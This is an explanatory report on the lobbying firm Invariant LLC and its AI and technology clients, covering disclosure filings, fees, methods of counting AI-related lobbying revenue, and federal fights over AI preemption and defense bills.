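# Invariant: Heather Podesta's lobbying firm and its AI company clients

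## The firm, its income and what lobbying reports disclose

Invariant LLC is a lobbying and communications firm in Washington, D.C. Companies and trade associations pay it to lobby Congress, the White House and federal agencies for them, and to advise them on politics and publicity. Heather Podesta, a lawyer and former congressional aide, founded the firm in 2007 as Heather Podesta + Partners and is still its chief executive. In 2025 it ranked eighth among American lobbying firms by reported federal lobbying income. Its clients have included AI developers such as Hugging Face and large technology companies such as Apple and Salesforce. In early 2026, only one firm earned more from lobbying that involved AI. Invariant Corporation, an Alabama defense contractor that also appears in lobbying records, is a different company.

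Most of what the public can learn about Invariant's work for these clients comes from forms the firm files under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA). This 1995 law requires lobbyists to register their clients and report their work each quarter, but the forms leave out a lot.

### From a Democratic firm to a bipartisan one

Podesta came to lobbying through tax and trade policy. According to Invariant's biography, *Heather Podesta*, she started as an aide to Senator Bill Bradley, a New Jersey Democrat, worked as a lawyer for the airlines' trade association, and then handled tax and trade for two members of the House Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law. She later became a partner at the law firm Blank Rome. When she left to start her own firm, she hoped for $1 million in first-year revenue and took in about $2.2 million, she told Zuss in *Heather Podesta on Building Invariant Into a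 Multidisciplinary Powerhouse*, a profile for the trade magazine PRWeek.

Accounts of the firm's initial size differ. Axios reported one employee, while WHC Insider's *Heather Podesta + Partners Rebrands as Invariant* (2017) reported two, counting Podesta, and six lobbyists after a year. The firm's biography lists six employees from the beginning. Zuss gives 22, which is hard to believe because Axios reported a team of only 16 a decade later.

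For its first seven years the firm employed only Democrats. It began hiring Republicans and lobbying both parties in 2014, according to *Top Five Lobbying Firms Silicon Valley Loves to Hire* (Black, 2025), an article in The Information. The firm took the name Invariant on March 29, 2017. Podesta told Axios that the idea came from the archbishop in the television series *The Crown*, and that the firm was no longer about her. Its clients then were mostly consumer brands, insurers and trade groups. WHC Insider named Home Depot, Cigna, Red Bull and the National Cannabis Industry Association, among others. But the firm already represented young technology companies too. Axios described Podesta as an early Washington voice for Snapchat, SpaceX and Fitbit, and according to Black, SpaceX had been a client for 14 years by 2025.

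Since then Invariant has expanded well beyond lobbying. Podesta described the business to Zuss as a mix of government relations, public affairs, strategic communications and business advice, and the firm also sells crisis communications. According to Zuss, it had 130 employees and more than 225 clients. The law requires disclosure only of the firm's lobbying, not its other services.

### What the forms contain

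A lobbying firm files a registration for each new client, naming the client, the lobbyists who will do the work and the issues they expect to raise. Each lobbyist must also list any covered official position, meaning a past government post specified by law, such as a job on a senator's staff. The firm classifies issues by three-letter codes, such as CPI for the computer industry or DEF for defense, and adds a short description in its own words.

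The firm then files a quarterly report for each client, giving its income from that client, the issues its lobbyists worked on, and the bodies they contacted, such as the Senate or the Department of Commerce. Firms round the income to the nearest $10,000 and give no exact figure when it is below $5,000. So when Invariant (2026) reported $100,000 from one client in a filing posted on July 18, 2026, the true sum could have been about $5,000 higher or lower. That difference is trivial for a client paying $100,000 but matters more for one paying $20,000. The firm files a termination report when it stops lobbying for a client. Invariant (2026) gave an end date of June 30, 2026 in one such report, with income of $60,000 for the final quarter.

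Lobbying reports can disclose little about the work they cover. The blogger cainhillier, in *Feeling the Elephant*, examined one from the last quarter of 2024, in which the firm West Front Strategies reported $60,000 from Microsoft. Under one heading its lobbyists listed emerging technologies, artificial intelligence, cloud computing, supply chain security, the law on websites' liability for what users post, privacy, and government surveillance. A second heading covered antitrust, and a third named two patent bills. The report doesn't show how much time the lobbyists spent on each subject or which members of Congress and aides they met.

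A reader also cannot tell what Microsoft wanted, because the entry on the patent bills gives only their titles and numbers. The law does not require a firm to state whether its client wants a bill passed, amended or killed. A firm reports one sum per client and need not divide it among the issues. When Invariant lists an AI bill on a report, the listing shows that its lobbyists worked on that bill for that client, but not which side they were on or how much the client paid for that work.

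Lobbying reports omit some paid influence. According to Bloomberg Government's *Top Lobbying Firms* (2026), individuals must register only if they spend at least 20% of their time lobbying and make at least two contacts with officials covered by the law. Advisers who don't meet both conditions do not appear in the reports, and work for foreign governments is disclosed separately to the Justice Department. Legis1, a service that compiles the filings, notes that the law also doesn't cover a firm's legal, consulting and public-affairs fees.

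Lobbying reports don't cover all the work that lobbying firms do for AI companies. Ian Kalin, who runs an AI defense company called TurbineOne, uses the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners for help with its messaging on AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reported in March 2026 that Forbes Tate has not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so the fees are not public. Invariant sells the same sort of service. Its income from that work is unknown, but its staffing gives a rough idea of the scale. Bloomberg Government's figure for the firm's revenue per lobbyist in 2025 works out to 57 lobbyists, and Legis1 counted 74. Invariant has 130 employees, so between 56 and 73 of them do something other than registered lobbying. Some are presumably support staff, so this doesn't measure revenue, but it suggests that the disclosed income is well short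 of the whole business.

### Total lobbying income

Invariant reported $47.17 million in federal lobbying income for 2025, up 11.6% from 2024, according to Bloomberg Government. Legis1 put the total at $47.2 million, from 218 clients. Both ranked the firm eighth.

LegiStorm's *Top 100 Lobbying Firms of 2025*, which covers only the first three quarters of that year, also ranked Invariant eighth, with $35.15 million from 180 clients. Subtracting that from the full-year totals leaves about $12 million for the last quarter, roughly in line with the earlier quarters. This figure is approximate because the totals come from different counters, who treat amended filings and subsidiaries differently. LegiStorm put the firm's median contract at $60,000. That looks like a quarterly figure, since the average client paid about $195,000 over the nine months, or $65,000 a quarter.

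Invariant has grown steadily but lost ground to competitors. Bloomberg Government's *What Are the Top 10 Lobbying Firms in the U.S.?* ranked it sixth for 2023, with $39.1 million in revenue. Two firms that used to be much smaller have since overtaken it. Ballard Partners, whose founder has raised money for Donald Trump since 2016, more than quadrupled its revenue in 2025 to $88 million, and Miller Strategies went from about $13 million to $51 million. Bloomberg Government attributes much of that year's lobbying boom to tariffs, the tax bill and ties to the president. Lobbying firms as a group took in 26% more in 2025 than in 2024, and Invariant grew less than half as fast. Some firms with Democratic roots did worse. Avōq, a bipartisan firm co-founded by the Democratic lobbyist Steve Elmendorf, shrank by about 6%.

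Law360's *Firms See Mixed Q3 Lobbying Results Ahead Of Midterms* reported in October 2026 that some firms had record third quarters while others declined. Calculating Invariant's own income for the year requires combining its separate client reports, such as those from July.

### AI-related revenue

The claim that Invariant is one of the leading AI lobbying firms is based on a Bloomberg Government analysis. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) used the analysis to report that lobbying firms earned more than $53 million in AI-related revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Mehlman Consulting, the firm of the Republican lobbyist Bruce Mehlman, earned the most, with more than $2.5 million, and Invariant came second.

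Oprysko gives no dollar figure for Invariant, but the firm ranked below Mehlman, so it probably earned little more than $2.5 million at most. If Invariant's total lobbying income stayed near $12 million a quarter, the income on its AI-related reports was about a fifth of that or less. For Mehlman, a smaller firm with about $28 million in lobbying income in 2025, the share would be closer to a third. The market is also so scattered that second place is a small share, since even the leader had only about 5% of the revenue.

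The public figure for 2025 is even less precise. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026), citing Bloomberg, named Invariant, Mehlman and Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck among the firms that made "millions" from AI lobbying that year.

These sums depend on how AI work is counted. Bloomberg Government searches the descriptions on quarterly reports for AI and a list of related keywords, then adds up the income on the reports that match. It warns that the income on a report with several issues may not all be for AI work, since firms don't have to itemize. For example, a hypothetical lobbying firm might report $60,000 from a client for the quarter and list a tax credit, a trade rule and AI as the issues. Counting the whole report gives the firm $60,000 in AI-related revenue, while splitting the money evenly among the issues gives it $20,000. Over a year of identical reports, the two methods would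 give $240,000 and $80,000 for the same work.

Congress.wiki's *Los Angeles Cleantech Incubator*, a page on an Invariant client that lobbied on energy funding, divides each filing's amount equally among the issues listed. This avoids the worst overcounting, but it has no more basis in how lobbyists spend their time. Counting the full amount in Microsoft's report from 2024 toward AI gives $60,000, while splitting it equally among the report's three headings gives $20,000. The heading that mentions AI also mentions six other subjects, and dividing the $20,000 equally among all seven leaves less than $3,000 for AI.

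The keyword list also leads to both overcounting and undercounting of AI lobbying. It includes robotics, "big data", "internet of things", smart glasses and self-driving cars, so a report can count as AI-related when the client's concern is road safety rules for vehicles. It does not include "semiconductor". Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) quotes Brownstein's disclosure for Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, as concerning "international trade in the semiconductor industry". A report containing only that phrase would not be counted, although few lobbying issues matter more to AI.

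Counting whole reports also favors large general practices. Their clients pay for work on taxes, trade and privacy, and the firm gets credit for all of it once AI appears anywhere on the form. Invariant, with its 218 clients, fits that description better than a small specialist does. The ranking is therefore decent evidence that many of Invariant's well-paying clients list AI among their issues, but weaker evidence of how much AI lobbying the firm does. Keenan Austin Reed, who heads the rival Alpine Group, told Bloomberg Government, "There is no such thing as an AI client," meaning that every client now has some AI in its business.

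The work also extends beyond AI regulation. Oprysko found that some of Washington lobbyists' newer clients hire them to help sell AI tools to government agencies, while others mainly want advance warning of what is coming. Similarly, Joel Richard, who co-chairs Invariant's technology and competition practice, told Bloomberg Government that companies come to Washington either for a market advantage or for government contracts.

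The same caution applies to Bloomberg's totals for the whole trade, which do not all belong in one series. Its December 2025 article put AI-related revenue at almost $92 million for the first three quarters of 2025. The March 2026 article gave a record $37.2 million for the fourth quarter and almost $130 million for the year. Those figures are consistent, and both articles print the same keywords and warnings. Oprysko's figures conflict with them. She reported that the $53 million for early 2026 was 36% more than a year before, which implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025. That would exceed the fourth-quarter record and leave only $53 million for the second and third quarters combined.

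Her article does not explain its method, but a longer keyword list or a different treatment of filings may explain the difference. The two totals are not directly comparable, so the gap between $37.2 million and $53 million does not mean that AI lobbying grew by 40% in three months. The growth rates are more reliable because each compares totals from the same count. AI lobbying grew 38% over the year to the end of 2025 on the older count, and 36% over the year to early 2026 on the newer one.

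## AI developers and chip makers: Cognition AI, Groq, Appen and Hugging Face

Bloomberg Government's ranking of Invariant includes large companies with many interests besides AI, but the firm has also worked for companies whose whole business is AI. Cognition AI sells software that writes code, Groq designs chips, Appen supplies training data, and Hugging Face hosts AI models that anyone can download. The publicly known fees were typical for Invariant, and at least two of the four companies are no longer clients.

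### Cognition AI

Cognition is a San Francisco company best known for Devin, a coding agent, which is a program that works through software tasks with little supervision. Investors valued the company at about $10 billion in September 2025 and at more than $26 billion less than nine months later, according to The Decoder's *AI coding agent Devin maker Cognition more than doubles its valuation* (2026). Its customers include Goldman Sachs, Mercedes-Benz and the US military. Cognition hired Invariant in September 2025, and Legis1 found no earlier federal lobbying by the company.

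Invariant's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) for Cognition shows how little a firm has to disclose at the start of an engagement. The registration took effect on September 23, 2025. Laura Joshua, who signs the firm's filings, signed it on October 9, sixteen days later and within the 45 days the law allows. It gives Invariant's address and identification numbers and describes it as a "government relations firm". For Cognition, Invariant gave a street address and the description "Artificial intelligence software developer." It did not mention Devin or the company's government customers, and the form did not require it to.

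The most informative part of the form is line 10, where Invariant named five lobbyists: Sean Sweeney, Theodore Tanzer, Joel Richard, Dena Baron Smith and Jack Schuler. All five had worked in government, and two had worked on federal spending, Baron Smith for the House Appropriations Committee and Schuler as budget director of the House Armed Services Committee. That team would suit a company that wants to sell to the government as well as one worried about regulation. The list is only a hint of the client's aims, though, because the form asks for everyone who "is expected to act as a lobbyist" for the client, and some of them may do very little.

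Invariant chose only one issue code on line 11, CPI (computer industry). It left out the codes for defense and for budget and appropriations, which makes it somewhat less likely that Cognition mainly wanted government contracts. Under "specific lobbying issues" on line 12, Invariant wrote "Artificial intelligence policy", which could cover safety testing, copyright, state AI laws, export controls or the government's own use of AI. Legis1 took the lack of a named bill to mean that Cognition might work across several policy areas. It could just as well mean that the company had not yet settled on any, or that Invariant preferred not to be specific.

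Invariant entered nothing under the last three items, which concern other organizations that pay for or direct the lobbying, foreign owners, and lobbyists' criminal convictions.

Congress.wiki lists three filings for Cognition totaling $100,000, but one is the registration, which reports no income. The full amount therefore comes from the reports for the third and fourth quarters of 2025. Only eight days of the third quarter fell after the registration took effect. If Invariant charged almost nothing for those days, Cognition paid close to $100,000 for the fourth quarter, well above the firm's average of about $65,000 per client per quarter that year. If Invariant charged the same amount for both quarters, Cognition paid $50,000 for each, which is below average. Either way, the cost was trivial for Cognition, which later reported annualized revenue of $492 million, or more than $100,000 every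 two hours.

The later reports are a little more specific than the registration. Congress.wiki, which names no bill, summarizes the work as monitoring the debate on AI policy and educating lawmakers and others about technology that supports software development. "Educating" could mean anything from demonstrating a product to arguing against a bill, so the summary doesn't establish what Cognition wanted. But the monitoring suggests that Cognition was paying partly for information about what Congress might do, which fits Oprysko's finding that some new AI clients mainly want advance warning.

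The engagement was still open at the end of 2025, since the fourth-quarter report was an ordinary one and not a termination.

### Groq

Groq, which has no connection to the chatbot Grok, designs chips for inference, when a trained model answers users' requests. It was lobbying in Washington about three years before it hired Invariant. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Clark Street Associates on behalf of Groq Inc* lists work on the defense authorization, defense spending and combined spending bills for fiscal year 2023. Clark Street's lobbyists contacted the House, the Department of Defense and, in one period, the Department of Health and Human Services. So Groq was already looking for government business, or at least government money.

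Invariant registered to lobby for Groq in the second quarter of 2025. LegiList, a site that compiles lobbying filings, also lists three ordinary quarterly reports for the rest of 2025 and a termination report for the first quarter of 2026. The engagement therefore lasted at least six months and at most a year. LegiList gives no income for any of the filings and names no bills, so the size of the account and its exact aims are unclear from the listing.

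The issue codes, which give a rough idea of the subjects, include computer industry and defense four times each, energy twice, and science and technology once. Defense was a regular part of the work, as it had been at Clark Street. The subject of the energy lobbying is less clear. Groq (2025) announced that on December 18, 2025, it signed a memorandum of understanding with the Department of Energy to explore working together on AI and advanced computing through the department's Genesis Mission, a program to use AI in science. Invariant may have lobbied on that program, and may also have lobbied on electricity for data centers, which would fall under the same code.

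Groq has been more open about its views on exports. Its *Advancing the American AI Stack* praised President Trump's executive order promoting exports of American AI. The company argued that earlier administrations had focused on restrictions, and that the United States should instead get its allies to adopt American systems before rivals supply alternatives. That policy would benefit a chip maker that hopes to sell abroad. Yet LegiList shows no use of the trade code, where a firm would normally report lobbying on exports. Invariant could have reported lobbying on the order under the computer industry code, but the codes alone don't show that it lobbied for Groq's position.

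Six days after the energy agreement, Groq announced a much larger deal with Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips. Nvidia paid to license Groq's technology and planned to build Groq's chip design into its own products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025). Some of Groq's executives left for Nvidia, and Groq said it would remain independent under a new chief executive. Senators Warren and Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia about the deal, citing a CNBC report that valued it at about $20 billion.

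Invariant then stopped lobbying for Groq in the first quarter of 2026. The deal may be why the contract ended, since a company with a new chief executive and a new relationship with its largest competitor has good reason to review its advisers. But the contract was also almost a year old, a point at which a client might drop a lobbying firm for ordinary reasons. The timing is the only evidence of a link, because termination reports require an end date but no explanation.

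### Appen and the translation clients

Appen AI Inc., based in Bellevue, Washington, belongs to the Australian company Appen Limited. It provides AI training data and data labeling, in which people tag images, text or recordings so that a model can learn from them.

Invariant's *Lobbying Registration* (2023) for Appen took effect on November 8, 2023, and Joshua signed it 41 days later, close to the legal limit. Invariant again named five lobbyists, but this time it chose only the defense code and listed the issue as "Data labeling and artificial intelligence infrastructure". This description is more specific than Cognition's and, with the defense code, points to military work. Invariant also had to disclose the parent company, because the form requires registrants to list any foreign entity that owns at least 20% of a client. It reported that Appen Limited owned all of Appen AI and contributed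 nothing to the lobbying.

Congress.wiki puts Appen's lobbying at $210,000 over three filings, an average of $70,000 each. It lists a first-quarter report, a second-quarter report with an amendment, and a third-quarter termination. These must be from 2025, because the site names H.R. 3838, the House version of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. The real total is lower if Congress.wiki counted both the second-quarter report and its amendment, rather than the amendment alone.

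Appen paid more than the aggregator's figure of $210,000. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Appen AI Inc* also lists reports for the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024, so Appen was a client for most of two years and probably paid well over that amount.

According to Congress.wiki, Invariant's lobbyists contacted Congress and the Department of Defense for Appen about issues including AI policy, funding, and provisions in H.R. 3838 on AI-enabled translation. Translation is a plausible interest for Appen, which sells language data. But Invariant had another client in the same field, so one company's lobbying could easily be mistaken for the other's.

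That client was Lilt, a California company that makes AI translation software. Bloomberg Government's *Silicon Valley AI Keen to Solve US-Ukraine Translator Shortages* reported in May 2022 that Lilt had paid Invariant $130,000 since late 2021. Lilt wanted the government to fund translation as part of its emergency aid to Ukraine, and also sought money in the defense bills and classified programs. The $40 billion aid package that the House passed that week set nothing aside for translation, but it mentioned reimbursing the Pentagon for "defense services", a broad category that might have included translation.

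Two later Invariant filings give much more detail about AI translation than is known about Appen. *Lobbying Report* (2024), for the third quarter, lists support for funding in the defense spending bill (H.R. 8774 and S. 4921) and in the bill that funds the Commerce and Justice Departments and science agencies (H.R. 9026 and S. 4797). *Lobbying Report* (2025), for the second quarter, lists translation under defense, intelligence and homeland security. In it, Invariant also reported talking to lawmakers about weather alerts from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, perhaps because those alerts need translating too. Its lobbyists contacted the House and the Senate in both quarters.

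Both reports list client number 1007060, which almost certainly belongs to Lilt. Invariant took on the aviation company Merlin Labs, client number 1006563, in July 2020. Saildrone, a maker of autonomous sea vessels that became a client in September 2021, has the number 1007096 in U.S. Senate records. If the numbers run in order, client 1007060 joined in 2021, which fits Lilt but is about two years too early for Appen.

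Congress.wiki may still be right about Appen. H.R. 3838 is not in the 2025 translation report, so the site did not simply copy Lilt's issues into Appen's entry. Invariant may well have represented two companies with an interest in military translation at the same time, and the lobbyist Charles Ladd worked for both. But the link between Appen and that bill depends on Congress.wiki's summary, which is weaker evidence than the reports Invariant signed for Lilt.

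### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs the best-known website for sharing AI models, including many open models, which anyone can download and run. In 2025 Black listed it first among five Invariant clients. But no known registration or quarterly report from Invariant names the company, so there is no public record of a fee, issue code or contacts.

Black may have made a mistake, but that is less likely because Invariant reposted the article on its own website. More likely, Hugging Face paid Invariant for something other than registered lobbying, as TurbineOne did at Forbes Tate. Invariant could also have lobbied for Hugging Face without reaching the thresholds for registration. Neither arrangement would appear in the lobbying records.

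Hugging Face's own policy positions, by contrast, are easy to find. In March 2025 the company responded to the White House's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan, a federal strategy for AI. In its response, Hugging Face (2025) described itself as a "community-driven" American company and the most widely used platform for sharing machine learning systems. AI News (2025) reported that the company asked the government to prioritize open-source development, and that the first of its three proposals was to strengthen open-source AI. The company has a commercial interest in this, since a site that hosts open models does better when more organizations release and use them.

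The Action Plan response is one of 22 submissions and statements to Congress and federal agencies that Hugging Face lists from June 2022 to March 2026. Others include comments on open-weight models, a proposed rule that would have made developers report on their most advanced models, and the security of AI agents. The company says its researchers and developers do this work, and it has no separate communications or global affairs department for policy.

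Almost none of this would appear in a lobbying report, even if Invariant had helped to write it, because the Lobbying Disclosure Act does not count testimony to a congressional committee or an answer to a published request for comment as a lobbying contact. The public can therefore read what Hugging Face asked for, but not what it paid Invariant to do. Cognition's aims are not public, although its fee to Invariant is.

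### OpenAI, Anthropic and other frontier developers

No known Invariant filing names OpenAI or Anthropic as a client. Black named OpenAI as a client of Akin Gump and Miller Strategies, and Bloomberg Government named it as a client of DLA Piper. Anthropic employs its own lobbyists and spent $1.01 million on them in the third quarter of 2025, ten times what Cognition had paid Invariant by the end of that year. Legis1 also identified Aquia Group, Tower 19 and Continental Strategy as outside firms that worked for Anthropic.

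These lists date from 2025, and a company can hire another lobbying firm at any time. Invariant also represents large companies that develop AI models alongside their main business, including Apple and SpaceX. But it evidently did not need the two best-known independent developers as clients to place near the top of the AI rankings.

### Smaller AI-related clients

Several smaller companies paid Invariant for work on AI or closely related technology. Invariant (2025) reported $60,000 from Air Space Intelligence, which makes software that predicts events and supports decisions. Merlin Labs paid $100,000 for the second quarter of 2026. Valthos, which builds AI tools for biodefense, paid $40,000 in the same quarter before the engagement ended on June 15, according to Legis1.

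| Client | Period | Income | Issue lobbied on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Space Intelligence | First quarter of 2025 | $60,000 | Funding for airspace monitoring in the defense bills for fiscal year 2026 | Invariant |
| Merlin Labs | Second quarter of 2026 | $100,000 | American-made autonomous aircraft systems for the military, in H.R. 8800 and S. 4784 | Invariant |
| Valthos | Second quarter of 2026 | $40,000 | AI for detecting biological threats, in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027 | Legis1 |

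All three companies, along with Lilt and Appen, wanted something from the yearly defense bills, and defense was one of Groq's main issues. Cognition was the only AI company with known filings that did not declare an interest in defense. Most of this work therefore looks like an effort to win military customers and funding rather than to influence how the government regulates AI.

The reports also vary in how explicitly they mention AI. Valthos's work would clearly match Bloomberg Government's keywords. Invariant's description of its work for Air Space Intelligence mentions only "airspace monitoring capabilities", so the $60,000 might not count as AI-related revenue. Other defense clients are even harder to classify. Invariant (2026) reported $80,000 from Mach Industries for the last quarter of 2025, for lobbying Congress and the Executive Office of the President on weapons, engines and munitions.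 Mach calls itself a defense systems technology company, but it is unclear from the report whether its weapons use AI.

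## Large technology clients and the federal fights over AI law

Invariant's biggest technology clients lobby on much more than AI. Apple paid the firm $170,000 for the first quarter of 2025, according to Legis1, more than any known quarterly fee from the AI startups. Invariant mentioned AI only briefly in a later report for Apple. SpaceX and Anduril have more at stake in AI, but how much they pay Invariant is uncertain.

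### Apple and Salesforce

Invariant's *Lobbying Report* for Apple, which Laura Joshua signed on April 20, 2026, has seven sections, on subjects including immigration, recycling and patents. Only the section on consumer issues mentions AI. In it, Invariant listed "monitor issues related to online content moderation and artificial intelligence" but named no AI bill.

The firm was more specific about the App Store, reporting that it educated policymakers on the App Store Freedom Act, the Parents Over Platforms Act and the App Store Accountability Act, with bill numbers for all three. Educating policymakers requires communicating with them, while monitoring an issue may only involve following events and updating the client. Invariant did contact the House and the Senate about the consumer issues, but those also included privacy, so it isn't clear that anyone discussed AI. If Apple still pays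 about $170,000 a quarter, Bloomberg Government's method would count all of it as AI-related revenue.

Apple also has many other lobbyists. It spent $10 million on federal lobbying in 2025, the most in its history, according to 9to5Mac, and Legis1 counted at least eight outside firms. Invariant's fee for the first quarter of that year equaled about 7% of the $2.45 million Apple reported for the same period. Apple's own report for the last quarter also covered AI and consumer protection.

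Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, pays Invariant less. Congress.wiki's *Salesforce, Inc* lists a total of about $320,000 across recent filings, one for each quarter of the year, for an average of around $80,000. It describes the work as covering privacy, AI policy and how companies use customer-management platforms. The only bill it names is the American Privacy Rights Act, a proposed national privacy law that Invariant monitored. That bill dates from 2024, so some of the filings may too.

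Salesforce also has a large in-house lobbying operation, on which it spent $3.88 million in 2025, based on the sum of Legis1's quarterly figures. The company filed several versions of its report for the first quarter of 2026, and the amount rose to $1.22 million in one of them, according to Legis1's *Salesforce Amends First Quarter Lobbying Disclosure, Spending $1.22M* (2026). That article lists AI regulation, digital trade, export controls and high-skilled immigration as the company's regular issues. AI is also the first policy priority listed in Salesforce's *2026 Political Engagement Report* (2026), but the list appears to be alphabetical.

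### SK Americas

SK Americas is the US arm of SK Group, a South Korean conglomerate with businesses in semiconductors, batteries and life sciences. Oprysko named it as an Invariant client in June 2026, and Legis1 confirmed in August that the firm had registered to represent it. Neither reported the fee or described the work. Another firm, Chartwell Strategy Group, earned $60,000 from SK Americas in each of the first two quarters of 2026, but Invariant's fee could be quite different.

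The record is fuller for SK hynix America, a related company that makes memory chips. According to ProPublica, Invariant represented it from April 2020 to February 2024 and earned about $1.95 million. Other firms began working for SK Americas in 2024, so the SK group seems to have moved its lobbying to that company.

Invariant's reports for SK hynix show how a firm can add AI to its work for an existing client. In early 2023, its lobbyists were educating officials on semiconductor supply chains and contacted Congress, the Commerce Department and the White House. By the second quarter they were only monitoring "proposals and issues related to semiconductors". In the third quarter Invariant added the words "and artificial intelligence (AI)" and listed contacts only with the House and the Senate. The fee was $140,000 in each quarter of 2023.

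Because of those few added words, Bloomberg Government's keyword count would have included a $140,000 account in AI-related revenue, although the client was paying no more than before. Most of the report was still about electric vehicles, recycling and drug ingredients.

### SpaceX and Anduril

SpaceX has been an Invariant client since about 2011, but its interest in AI law is much newer. It has owned xAI, which develops the Grok models, since February 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival...* (November 2026). The documents SpaceX filed in May for its initial public offering describe plans for data centers in space and a range of legal and regulatory risks around Grok, according to Swift (2026), *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*.

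It is unconfirmed whether Invariant has mentioned AI in its reports for SpaceX since SpaceX acquired xAI. An August 2026 Legis1 article on SpaceX's lobbying discusses rocket launches, radio spectrum, satellite broadband and government contracts, but not AI. This suggests that AI was not a prominent part of SpaceX's lobbying, although the article doesn't cover Invariant's work specifically. xAI may also have kept its own lobbyists.

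Invariant's recent income from SpaceX is also uncertain. *Dems Double Down on Fundraising From SpaceX and Palantir Lobbyists* (Shaw, 2025) called Invariant SpaceX's top lobbying firm. Squire Patton Boggs was earning $80,000 a quarter from SpaceX before its contract ended in June 2026. If Invariant was still the best-paid firm, it earned at least as much. SpaceX reported spending $750,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, according to Legis1.

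Anduril makes autonomous systems for the military and border agencies. Black listed it as an Invariant client in 2025 without giving a fee, mentioning AI or naming any bills. A U.S. Senate record shows that Anduril's in-house lobbyists worked on homeland security spending legislation for 2026, covering autonomous surveillance towers and funding and policy for "unmanned and autonomous systems." Invariant may have worked on the same issues, but Anduril's own report doesn't establish that.

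### Why clients hire lobbyists

Joel Richard, who worked on the Cognition and Apple accounts, told Bloomberg Government in March 2026 that the release of ChatGPT had made AI "a focus point for everyone". He said the issue now went well beyond technology policy and that every sector was looking for an advantage or a contract.

Richard has an obvious interest in saying that everyone needs a lobbyist, but the filings partly support him. Merlin Labs and Valthos wanted the Pentagon to use their kind of product. The reports for Apple and SK hynix suggest the more modest aim of finding out what the government is about to do. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a rival firm, told Oprysko that many companies just want to "make sure they're not blindsided".

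### The fight over state AI laws

States have moved faster than Congress to regulate AI, so a company that sells one product nationwide may have to follow several sets of rules. The Trump administration and large AI companies want preemption, meaning a federal law or order that overrides state laws. The main risk is that Congress could override state rules without putting much in their place.

The first attempt came in the summer of 2025, when Trump's allies in Congress added a ten-year bar on enforcing state AI laws to the Republican tax and spending bill. The Senate removed it at the last minute after Republican senators objected, Bloomberg Government reported that December.

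Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". The department has to persuade a court to strike down a state law, and a later president could withdraw the order, so a lasting policy would need an act of Congress. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, was already working on a bill.

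In March 2026 the White House released its own framework for AI policy. After focusing on the White House for more than a year, lobbyists turned to the lawmakers who could carry out the framework or block it, according to Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going* (2026).

The main AI bills before Congress at the end of 2026 would regulate the industry more heavily. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compared three of them, none of which had become law by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

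| Proposal | Main differences |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

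None of the three would override stronger state laws, so none would give the industry the single national standard it wants. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months.

Invariant's known reports don't link its large clients to any of these measures. The Apple report covers the quarter in which the White House released its framework, but doesn't mention the framework or preemption. For Salesforce, Congress.wiki refers only to AI policy in general, and Invariant used the same phrase when it registered to lobby for Cognition. Preemption could fall under any of these descriptions. But firms must by law list bill numbers and executive actions where practicable, so it's somewhat less likely that preemption was a large part of the work. Invariant has more than 200 other clients, and some of them may have named preemption.

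The clients' positions are also unclear. Salesforce lists its priorities by subject but doesn't say what it wants done about them. Many national companies would presumably prefer one set of rules to fifty, but that doesn't show that Apple or Salesforce asked Invariant to argue for one.

There is no evidence that Invariant changed the outcome. Bloomberg Government attributed the end of the ten-year bar to objections from Senate Republicans. Invariant was also one of many firms in the debate. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) counted more than 3,500 lobbyists who worked on AI issues in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. If all of Invariant's registered lobbyists had worked on AI, they would have made up about 2% of those AI lobbyists.

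The evidence is stronger for one of Invariant's rivals, Bruce Mehlman, who met Trump and the commerce secretary at the White House on December 10, 2025, the day before the executive order. Bloomberg Government reported that the people at the meeting successfully pressed for more exports of AI chips and tools. That lobbying concerned exports rather than state laws, and no comparable account exists for Invariant.

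By June 2026, Richard was paying more attention to public opinion. "Changing public attitudes toward AI are becoming a bigger part of the policy conversation," he told Oprysko, adding that concern about AI was one of the few issues that drew attention from both parties. Polls support his point about public attitudes. Oprysko cited a March Gallup survey in which seven in ten Americans opposed data centers in their area. A 2025 Pew survey found that half the public was more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

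Attention from both parties hasn't yet led to much joint legislation. The SAFE AI Act, for example, has only one Republican backer. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that this made strong AI legislation much more likely, although Trump would still have to sign it. Clients that want light regulation may therefore find Congress harder to lobby.

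### AI in the defense authorization acts

Invariant's filings are much more specific about the defense authorization act, the yearly law that sets defense policy. The act can change the rules AI companies work under and direct the Pentagon toward the kinds of products they sell. Funding comes from a separate appropriations act, so companies often lobby on both.

The biggest dispute over rules in the act for fiscal year 2026 concerned AI chips. Lawmakers dropped provisions that would have limited chipmakers' sales to China, Bloomberg Government reported. Groq had publicly argued for exporting American AI, but LegiList's entries don't connect Invariant's work for the company to the chip provisions. SK hynix also had a commercial interest in chip exports, but Invariant stopped representing its American subsidiary in 2024.

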